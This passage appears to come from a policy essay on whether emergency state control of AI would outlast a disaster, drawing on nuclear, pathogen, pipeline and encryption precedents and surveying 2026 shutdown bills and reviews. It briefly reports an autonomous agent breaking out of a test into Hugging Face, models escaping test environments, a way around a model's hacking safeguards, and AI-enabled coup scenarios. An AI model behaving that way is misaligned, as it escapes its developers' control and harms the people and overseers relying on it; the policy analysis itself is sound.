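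The government gave up some of its control in 1954, for several reasons. It now had enough uranium for its weapons. An experimental reactor had produced a little electricity in December 1951, and companies that the commission had given access to its secret work were interested in producing more. President Eisenhower, a Republican, wanted a private nuclear industry and the freedom to share reactor technology with allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors, though they had to lease the fuel from the government. The commission declassified most of its writing on reactor technology in 1955. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel, and from 1973 it required owners of power reactors to own theirs. The government continued to enrich uranium until it sold that business in 1998.

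State ownership therefore lasted far longer than it had for radio or telephones. One reason is that the government had built the industry itself, so there were no former owners waiting to take it back, and the government had to find companies willing to take it on. Unlike Daniels, who had defended the Navy's monopoly, the commission was encouraging companies to build plants by the mid-1950s, partly because it wanted their money and expertise.

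The 1954 law that let companies into the nuclear industry also introduced licensing, much as the 1920 railway law had returned the railways to their owners and tightened their regulation. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission and gave licensing to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which still handles it. Some of this control may now be loosening. According to the trade publication VKTR, the Department of Energy has offered reactor developers a faster route that avoids the NRC's long public review, partly to supply electricity for AI data centres. Developers would still need federal approval, but it would come from the department that is promoting the reactors.

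The secrecy category changed least. The 1954 act kept its definition almost word for word, but made declassification easier. Officials could now release data that posed no "undue risk" to security, where the old law had demanded no adverse effect at all. They have released a great deal since then, and they have rarely used the power against private citizens:

- In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 printed copies of an issue after the commission objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb.
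- In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, when the commission asked them to.
- In 1979 the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case when others published much the same information.
- In 2001 the energy secretary ruled that some privately developed information about enriching uranium with lasers was Restricted Data.

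The *Progressive* case is the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against someone who refused to comply, and it ended before the higher courts could rule on whether the restriction was constitutional. Howard Morland wrote the article without a security clearance, and Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether something he could work out was really a secret. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls the policy of classifying private work "constitutionally questionable". The government's rules for managing Restricted Data were still in force in August 2026 (eCFR's *Title 10*), and in December 2025 Congress enacted a provision that stops officials from automatically declassifying documents if doing so might release Restricted Data.

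The part of this secrecy that covers the design of the hydrogen bomb looks like a sensible precaution. Any American government that knew how to make the bomb would probably have kept the design secret, even without the alarm of 1946, and the design is as dangerous now as it was then. The automatic rule that covers private citizens is the best candidate for a true ratchet among the technology cases. Congress adopted it at a frightened moment, after failing to agree on anything narrower, and it has lasted 80 years. It is harder to explain as a precaution, because the United States protects its other military secrets without such a rule.

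Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule may well already cover AI models. If a model worked out how to build part of a nuclear weapon, its answer could be a federal secret as soon as it appeared on the screen.

### Dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters

Until the 1990s, an American laboratory could keep and share most dangerous germs with little federal oversight. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist with laboratory training, ordered plague bacteria by mail. In response, Congress passed a law the next year that required laboratories to register before sending or receiving the most dangerous pathogens, but it did not regulate laboratories that only kept them.

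In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Patriot Act, passed that October, barred several groups of people from possessing pathogens on a federal list, including anyone with a serious criminal record. A law of June 2002 went much further, requiring every laboratory that held a listed pathogen to register and everyone with access to pass a federal background check. Congress gave the scheme no expiry date, and it is still in force.

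The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges. A National Academies panel later said that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the 2002 rules would probably not have stopped the attack, since Ivins had authorised access. The government still kept the registration and background checks, and since 2012 it has also required laboratories to keep assessing the reliability of staff who handle the most dangerous agents.

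The government has rolled back very little of this system. Regulators review the list every two years and sometimes remove pathogens, including three species of *Brucella* bacteria in early 2025, but the registration and the checks remain. This is closer to a deliberate permanent reform than to a temporary power that officials refused to give up. Congress had begun similar regulation in 1996, and natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents would have given it other reasons to continue, but the letters almost certainly made the rules stricter and brought them in sooner. The scheme faces little organised opposition because it affects a few hundred laboratories, many of which depend on government money.

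### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

On May 7, 2021, a criminal group's ransomware locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days, and drivers queued for petrol.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, had been able to regulate pipeline security since 2007. It had chosen to issue voluntary guidelines even though several people had called for mandatory standards, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's note *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. So the attack led officials to use a power they already had.

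The first directive, TSA's *Enhancing Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021), took effect three weeks after the attack and was due to expire in a year. It required critical pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to the government. A second directive, in July, required them to adopt specific technical defences. TSA issued both under emergency authority, which let it skip the usual public consultation, and a board of senior officials then ratified them. GPA Midstream (2021) and other trade associations objected to the second directive and to how TSA had drafted it. They had worked with the agency under a less strict system for nearly two decades.

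TSA revised both directives that December and renewed both in 2022, 2023 and 2024. It renewed the second again from May 3, 2025 (Dragos, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F*, 2025). In 2022 the agency said it would propose a permanent rule within a year (Inside Cybersecurity, *TSA revises pipeline cybersecurity directives at one-year mark, plans formal rulemaking*), but it didn't publish the proposal until November 2024. In January 2026 it was still relying on the second series of directives and asked for approval to keep collecting the companies' security plans for another three years. TSA estimated that about 100 companies would spend 80,231 hours a year on this paperwork, or roughly 800 hours each (PolicyRisk, *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*).

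A five-day shutdown led to emergency rules that were still in force more than four years later. The rules became easier to comply with in July 2022, when TSA stopped prescribing most of the technical steps and instead told companies what results to achieve (TSA 2022). As in France, the threat behind the rules hasn't gone away. But the procedure is harder to defend, because TSA has renewed emergency orders year after year for a risk it plainly regards as permanent, while the ordinary rulemaking that would open them to public comment has been slow.

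### Encryption

Controls on encryption came from the Cold War, and no single disaster prompted them. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, like missile parts, so exporters needed a government licence. This bothered few people while the main users were armies, diplomats and banks. It became a serious problem in the 1990s, when software companies wanted to sell secure products worldwide.

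American companies could easily export encryption only if it was weak, usually with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 (2^16) times harder to guess than a 40-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days, so the 40-bit products that companies could freely sell abroad gave almost no protection against a determined attacker.

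The National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI wanted to keep the controls, because strong encryption would stop them from reading messages. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls but leave the government with a copy of each key, and hardly anyone bought the chip.

Opposition to the export rules came from several directions. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then gave up. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued for the right to publish encryption code, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the export rules violated free speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, so it never became a settled precedent. Companies complained that they were losing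 sales to foreign competitors, and researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

In January 2000 the administration let companies export most commercial encryption after a single review, and lifted most controls on publicly available source code. All three pressures probably mattered, but foreign supply may have mattered most. Because foreigners could get strong encryption from other suppliers, the controls reduced the companies' sales without keeping the technology from foreigners. Otherwise, the government could have told the companies that security justified their lost sales.

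Some reporting rules and bans on sales to sanctioned countries remain. The NSA also looked for other ways to read encrypted messages. Documents Snowden leaked showed that it had been secretly working to weaken commercial encryption products and technical standards.

### Which forms of control lasted, and how much do they resemble control of AI?

| Form of control | Main cases | What happened to it | Nearest AI equivalent |
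|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership or operation | Radio, telephones, nuclear reactors and fuel | Ended almost completely, after 1 to 27 years | The state takes over an AI company |
| Licensing | Nuclear reactors, pathogens | Still in force | A licence to train or release a model |
| Secrecy | Nuclear data | Covers less than in 1946, but the power remains | Classified research or model weights |
| Surveillance and reporting | Pathogens, pipelines | No real retreat so far | Access to user records, incident reports |
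| Export limits | Encryption | Mostly lifted in 2000 | Limits on sending models abroad |

Ownership is expensive and makes the government answerable for everything that goes wrong. When telephone charges rose in 1919, people blamed Burleson. Under a licence, the company pays for the work and receives most of the complaints, so officials have less reason to give up control. Secrecy is even less of a burden on the government, and the people who might object often can't find out what they are missing.

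Controls are also more likely to last if they still work, so their form doesn't explain everything. The United States still restricts exports of nuclear equipment, long after it gave up restricting most encryption. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and material that inspectors can weigh, whereas anyone can copy encryption software for free.

None of these technologies is a close match for AI. The telephone industry of 1918 resembled today's AI industry as a business, since it had a few large companies that constantly needed new capital. AT&T installed 168,000 telephones in the first quarter of 1919, at about $150 each. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run networks best when the technology is stable and needs little new investment, and frontier AI is far from meeting either condition. But nobody thought a telephone could kill thousands of people, so Congress could return the system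 without worrying about what its owners might do with it.

Atomic energy is closer to AI in the scale of possible harm, but much less similar in other respects. The government invented the bomb, owned every plant and had no customers, whereas private companies built today's frontier models and millions of people already use them at work. A government monopoly on AI, like the one on atomic energy in 1946, would take something away from all of those people. Secrecy would be easier to copy, and a limited form of it has begun without a disaster. In August 2026 Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to publish the details of its framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, under which it asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

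The pathogen rules are meant to stop a few people from misusing something that many others study for good reasons, as a licence for AI models would be. They work as well as they do because bacteria are kept in freezers that an inspector can count. But controlling physical samples leaves a gap, because scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. An open-weight model is more like that sequence than a frozen sample, because it is information that people can copy.

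Of all the triggers, the Colonial attack most resembles an AI misuse disaster, but the response to it differed from the one in the scenario of an attack on banks and power companies. TSA required the victims, pipeline companies, to defend themselves better and did not regulate the hackers' tools. A government could respond to an AI-enabled cyberattack in the same way, by tightening security rules for banks and electricity companies without licensing any AI models.

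Encryption is the controlled technology most like AI. It was software with many legitimate users, including people who needed it to protect themselves, and free copies were already available abroad. The case gives some support to doubts that controls on open-weight models could last. But the companies and campaigners who opposed encryption controls in the 1990s were arguing with officials who could only warn of future harm. Winning might have been much harder if someone had just used PGP to help shut down the banks.

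## What powers over AI could a government take after a disaster?

A government that wanted to control AI in the week after a disaster would have to start with existing law. The United States has no general law that lets officials license AI models or shut them down, but officials could try to use several older powers that Congress wrote to deal with factories, foreign enemies, telephone lines and patents. The more these powers cover AI, the less the government would need from Congress at first.

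### What American law already allows

The Defense Production Act, passed in September 1950 early in the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Its definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so after an attack on banks and power companies the president could use it to claim computing power or to make AI companies help with repairs. It is poorly suited to stopping a company from releasing a model, because its purpose is to get things made and delivered.

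The act also lets the government demand information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used this power to make developers report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The act has shrunk since the Korean War. Four of its seven original parts lapsed in 1953, including price controls and the power to requisition property. Most of what remains has an expiry date, which Congress has extended dozens of times.

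In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. It instead used its power as a customer, labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring it from military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in September, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Officials more often apply the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments, notes Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. An AI company that refuses a government request can therefore lose military contracts even if no law obliges it to agree.

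The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the sanctions law behind most declared emergencies, lets the president freeze assets and block trade in response to threats that come largely from abroad. Treasury rules based on this law have restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. If foreign hackers carried out an attack, the president could sanction them within hours, and perhaps the foreign developer of a model they used. But the law gives the president very little power over an American company with American customers. It also exempts "informational materials", which was one reason federal courts blocked a ban on TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that published model weights are informational materials too.

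The government can impose export controls without an emergency. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send technology abroad or to share it with a foreigner inside the United States, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual public consultation and court review. The department can also impose a requirement on a single company by private letter, as it did in April 2025 when it told Nvidia to get a licence before selling its H20 chip to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply.

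Export controls do little to restrict open-weight models because the department's rules mostly exempt published software and information. Officials could narrow that exemption, but developers would then make the free-speech argument that Daniel Bernstein made about encryption code. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

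Emergency communications powers are more drastic. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is a successor to the 1912 law that let the Navy take over radio stations. It lets the president close or take over stations in a war, a disaster or another national emergency. If war threatens, the president can do the same to wire communications, which might include internet lines. A criminal gang's attack on the banks would probably not count as a threat of war. Even if it did, disconnecting a data centre would also cut off its other customers, which might include hospitals or banks. No president is known to have used the power against the internet.

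The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publication would harm national security. The order lasts a year and agencies can renew it. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, some on private inventions, though outsiders can't tell how many concern AI. AI companies can avoid the law by not applying for patents, and they already keep their training methods as trade secrets. Atomic secrecy law might cover a model's answers about nuclear weapons, but would not cover its advice on breaking into a bank.

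These powers give the government some control over foreigners, exports, its own suppliers and physical networks, but hardly any over a private American company that trains a model and offers it to Americans. Most of the control in the scenario would fall on such companies.

### Higher starting points in Europe and China

The European Union would need far fewer new powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, and require companies to restrict or withdraw models that pose a serious risk across the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and companies can challenge them in court. The Commission can use these powers without an emergency. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, though, so a European government that wanted securitized control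 would have to use its own laws.

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register public generative AI services and pass a security assessment. Chinese law also obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services and lets the government restrict internet access in a public security emergency. The government cut Xinjiang off from most of the internet for about ten months after riots there in 2009. Officials have few formal powers left to gain after a disaster, though one could lead them to use their existing powers more harshly.

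The same licensing rule would therefore count as a large rise in the United States, a small one in Europe and almost none in China.

### Voluntary testing and a secret request

By late 2026 the American government had more influence over AI than its laws suggest. Under an order that Trump signed in June, it asks to see frontier models up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

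Lawyers and policy analysts criticised the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it set out the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to avoid ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Both could be right, since an arrangement can be formally voluntary and still leave companies little choice. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result a de facto licensing system. The testing framework was still unpublished, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

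On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members. The task force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its announced job is to coordinate and report, so it adds no legal power over companies. But if a disaster happened soon, an intelligence official would lead the first group to meet about it, which makes a security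 response more likely.

The clearest example of informal control concerns cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

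On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not announce a pause, but they said they would not publish their methods and would switch their own systems to stronger encryption by mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They agreed with much of what the government wanted, unlike the software companies that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s.

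VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several of them. He says this is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He names neither the models nor his sources, so the claim is hard to check. If it is accurate, officials are already getting companies to do things that no statute requires. VandeHei considers this smart and proactive, and it may well be. A researcher who later measures how much a disaster increased state control should still count it as part of the starting level.

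### Proposals that are already written

Several politicians and companies have drafted stronger powers. None had become law by early December 2026.

The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order the shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

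Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would cover an AI system if the computing needed to train it costs over $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that incident, because the incident began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

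California might act sooner. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would also have to develop verified shutdown procedures and have their models independently tested throughout development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

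In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown requirement. He revived the idea this September amid alarm over AI systems that had acted outside their developers' control (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). This fits Higgs's account of opportunism, since the proposal existed before the alarm. It also fits Posner and Vermeule's point that a crisis can supply information, since Newsom had new evidence that models could escape a test environment.

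Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and are still taking advice on the wording. Jacobs says it would include a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". She also promises due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger rules of their own.

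Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that poses an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company has not published the full text. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) expects much to depend on what "imminent" means and who has to prove it. Neely welcomes a test that a court can enforce but doubts whether the regulated party should write it.

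| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Announced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | Secretary of homeland security | Consultation with two other officials |
| California recommendations | An emergency involving a dangerous model | The state | None specific to shutdown orders |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not yet announced | Due process, without details |
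| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge has to agree first |

No expiry date has been announced for any of the proposed emergency powers. A permanent power to respond to emergencies may be reasonable, since fire brigades have one. The triggers are a bigger concern because most are vague. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says it is unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown and that the procedure may be untested. Only Anthropic's draft sets numerical triggers, but someone would still have to estimate in advance how many people a model might kill.

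Other proposals would set up routine controls. Senator Mark Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have defence, intelligence and health agencies help set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a model bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on December 4. It would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys powerful systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

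Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, surveys these ideas and favours going further, to an expert agency with its own funding. She also wants AI companies to know who their customers are, as banks must. This would address one worry in the scenario, the attackers' use of stolen accounts.

Nationalisation has fewer supporters. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for the government to use the Defense Production Act to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. The law makes this very difficult. The act's power to requisition property has lapsed, and it required compensation, as the Constitution does whenever the government takes private property for public use. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court also ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress.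 Congress could pass a new law and pay for the shares, but a single AI company may now be worth more than a trillion dollars.

### Companies prepare for "the day after"

AI companies are also preparing for a disaster. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event, according to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. They think the likeliest event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. (OpenAI said it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.)

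The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believed regulation had no chance of passing in October, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. They are opportunists in Higgs's sense, and a legislature that has to act within days will usually adopt a draft that someone has already written. The companies' knowledge could make such a law better, since few legislators understand how the models work. It could also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, much as AT&T came out stronger from the year the government ran the telephones.

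### What could keep the rise small

Trump has told foreign audiences that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI, Kornbluh reports, and he could veto any of the federal bills. A veto would probably stop them in ordinary times, but that is less certain after an attack that left people without power for a week. One Democratic aide reminded Curi that the parties had cooperated in 2008 and during the Covid-19 pandemic. But Trump's administration also set up the pre-release reviews and asked for the cryptography pause, so he may object to public rules that bind the government as well as the companies. If so, he might respond to a disaster with more private requests and very little legislation.

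The economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and Curi notes that slowing construction could hurt it when it is already fragile. This is a strong reason not to shut models down for long, especially if banks and utilities use them for defence, but a weaker reason not to require licences or records, which cost the economy much less. Economic dependence might therefore push the government towards less visible controls like these, which are also the kinds that lasted in earlier emergencies.

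A government may also be unable to carry out its own orders. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for drug oversight, according to Kornbluh. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway AI system. Weak capacity limits what a government can do in the first week, but it also gives officials an argument for larger budgets afterwards.

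### The four measures in the scenario

Under the law in December 2026, a government could impose some of the scenario's four measures (access to user records, officials inside the companies, licences and a halt on open-weight releases) more easily than others.

The attackers' records would be the easiest for a government to get. American law already lets companies voluntarily disclose user data when lives are in danger, and investigators can get a warrant for the rest. A standing demand for everyone's records would be harder to defend in court. The Defense Production Act might cover facts about how a company trains its models and how many customers it has, but courts would probably require much stronger justification before officials could read millions of private conversations.

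The government could place officials inside the companies almost at once if the companies agreed, and after such an attack most probably would. Those with military contracts would be under particular pressure, since the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' plants and has shown what can happen to an AI company that refuses. In November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) already argued that the security of frontier AI laboratories is a national security responsibility.

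A mandatory domestic licence for AI models would need an act of Congress. The executive branch could make the 30-day review feel compulsory and require licences to send models abroad, but it has no clear authority to stop an American company from training a model or selling it to Americans. Congress can act quickly, though. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and after an AI disaster legislators would already have several bills to choose from.

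The halt on open-weight releases would have the weakest legal basis. Sanctions might work against a foreign developer, but an American one could claim the exemption for published information and free speech protections. Pending bills would not help much. The Kill Switch Act applies to systems that earn an operator at least $500 million a year, so it would probably not cover a model that its developer gives away.

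Most of the 2026 shutdown proposals respond to the fear that a model will escape its developer's control, but in the scenario the models did what their users asked. Shutting down the frontier model after the attack would not restore the banks, and it would take a tool away from the engineers trying to repair the damage. Congress might still pass a shutdown power, because the text is already written and voters would want action.

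These proposals will also help anyone who later tries to measure a ratchet, because they are a dated public record of which powers politicians wanted before any disaster and how much support each one had. If California adopts a shutdown law in the spring of 2027 and the attack comes in the autumn, that law should not be counted as an effect of the attack. A federal licence that had no majority before the attack and passes six weeks after it would be much better evidence that the disaster increased state control.

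## Would control over AI recede less than earlier emergency powers did?

The American government took something like emergency control of two frontier models in June 2026 and gave it up within three weeks. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, in the United States or elsewhere, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that officials worried about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic called the problem narrow. The commerce secretary withdrew the requirement on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls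 on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

The practice of asking for permission outlasted the ban. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it did not get approval for a broad launch until July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, interprets the ban on Anthropic's models as an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the supposedly voluntary review involuntary preapproval. No disaster had happened, so this is only a small test of the ratchet thesis, but it shows that a government can withdraw an order and keep doing much of what the order was for.

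### Models that nobody can recall

A danger that never clearly ended has helped to preserve emergency powers before, as in Israel. Wars usually end with a treaty or a surrender, but a downloaded model keeps working as long as someone has a copy. In the scenario, the open-weight model that the attackers used would still be on thousands of computers three years later, so officials who wanted to keep their new powers could truthfully say that the next attackers already had it.

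Still, an old model can become less dangerous. One that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as engineers repair those flaws and replace old systems. Advice on making a pathogen stays useful for longer, because human bodies can't be updated like software. So an emergency that began with a cyberattack may have a natural end, while one that began with a biological attack may not.

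The spread of copies also makes some controls pointless. A ban on new American releases would not affect old copies or foreign models, and foreign supply helped to end the encryption controls of the 1990s. American politics also currently favours open models. Congress is advancing a bill to promote American open-source AI (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance is lobbying to keep open-weight models available, partly because they make AI cheaper (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Even Chinese models faced no blanket ban as of mid-October, only narrower measures such as limits on government purchases (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

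Foreign supply might not weaken controls as much as it did in the 1990s, because American officials regard Chinese AI as a threat. If the attackers had used a Chinese model, Congress might punish Americans for using it, even if that did little to stop the next attack. Still, foreign supply is the best reason to expect that a ban on open-weight releases would be short. If people were still afraid, officials would probably turn to controls that seemed more likely to work, such as monitoring who uses AI and for what.

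### Cheaper enforcement and fewer people who can refuse

Enforcement used to take a lot of people. American price controls needed tens of thousands of paid staff, which made them expensive and conspicuous. Suppose an agency wants to check 10 million AI conversations a day for signs of an attack. If one analyst can read 500 a day, it needs 20,000 analysts. If an AI system reads everything and passes on one conversation in 100,000, a single analyst can read the remaining 100 in a morning. (These numbers are invented, and a real system would miss some attacks and flag some innocent people.) Cost then gives the government little reason to end the programme, and far fewer employees know enough about it to object or talk to a journalist.

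*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and military service. Governments that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and AI could put other governments in a similar position. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and a government has to be careful about harming the population it recruits them from. Automated forces would weaken both limits. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person, and no longer needs human supporters to stage a coup.

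If this is right, the wartime bargains that Posner and Vermeule describe, in which people gained rights because a government needed their help, would become rarer.

The argument is less convincing about how emergency powers end. Legislatures, voters and organised industries ended most of the powers that lapsed in the past century, and soldiers or police officers who refused orders ended hardly any. Such refusals matter more for preventing a coup, which is a different risk from a ratchet. Forethought says its scenarios require AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and most also require governments and armies to depend on it. AI has improved greatly since then, but people still staff the police, the army and the courts. For now, cheap surveillance is the more serious concern. That could change if governments automated those institutions while emergency controls were still in force.

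Voters can end a power they dislike, as the British did with identity cards. But licences to train frontier models may provoke less opposition, because hardly anyone will ever apply for one, whereas every British adult had an identity card. Elections may also not settle the matter for long. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements for AI developers as soon as he took office, but Axios' *AI+ Government* describes how his administration later began to intervene company by company, without clear rules.

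Public opinion might even favour keeping the controls. The Center for American Progress mentions growing distrust of AI, increasingly expressed as anger at data centres. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe Team Human, a new public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. This evidence is thin, and neither source shows what voters would think of emergency controls three years after an attack. Voters would probably resent a rule that removed a popular AI product, but not notice most other controls.

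### What secrecy hides

When Anthropic switched off Fable, its customers knew at once. But if officials quietly persuade a company not to release a model, outsiders don't know what they are missing, so nobody campaigns for its release. Secrecy can also hide whether a control works, which makes it hard for opponents to show that it doesn't.

Much of the current American system is already secret. The order that Trump signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified benchmark to decide how capable a model must be to fall under the review. The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order did not classify the framework's other parts, but a White House official said this "doesn't mean we are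 going to broadcast them to everyone".

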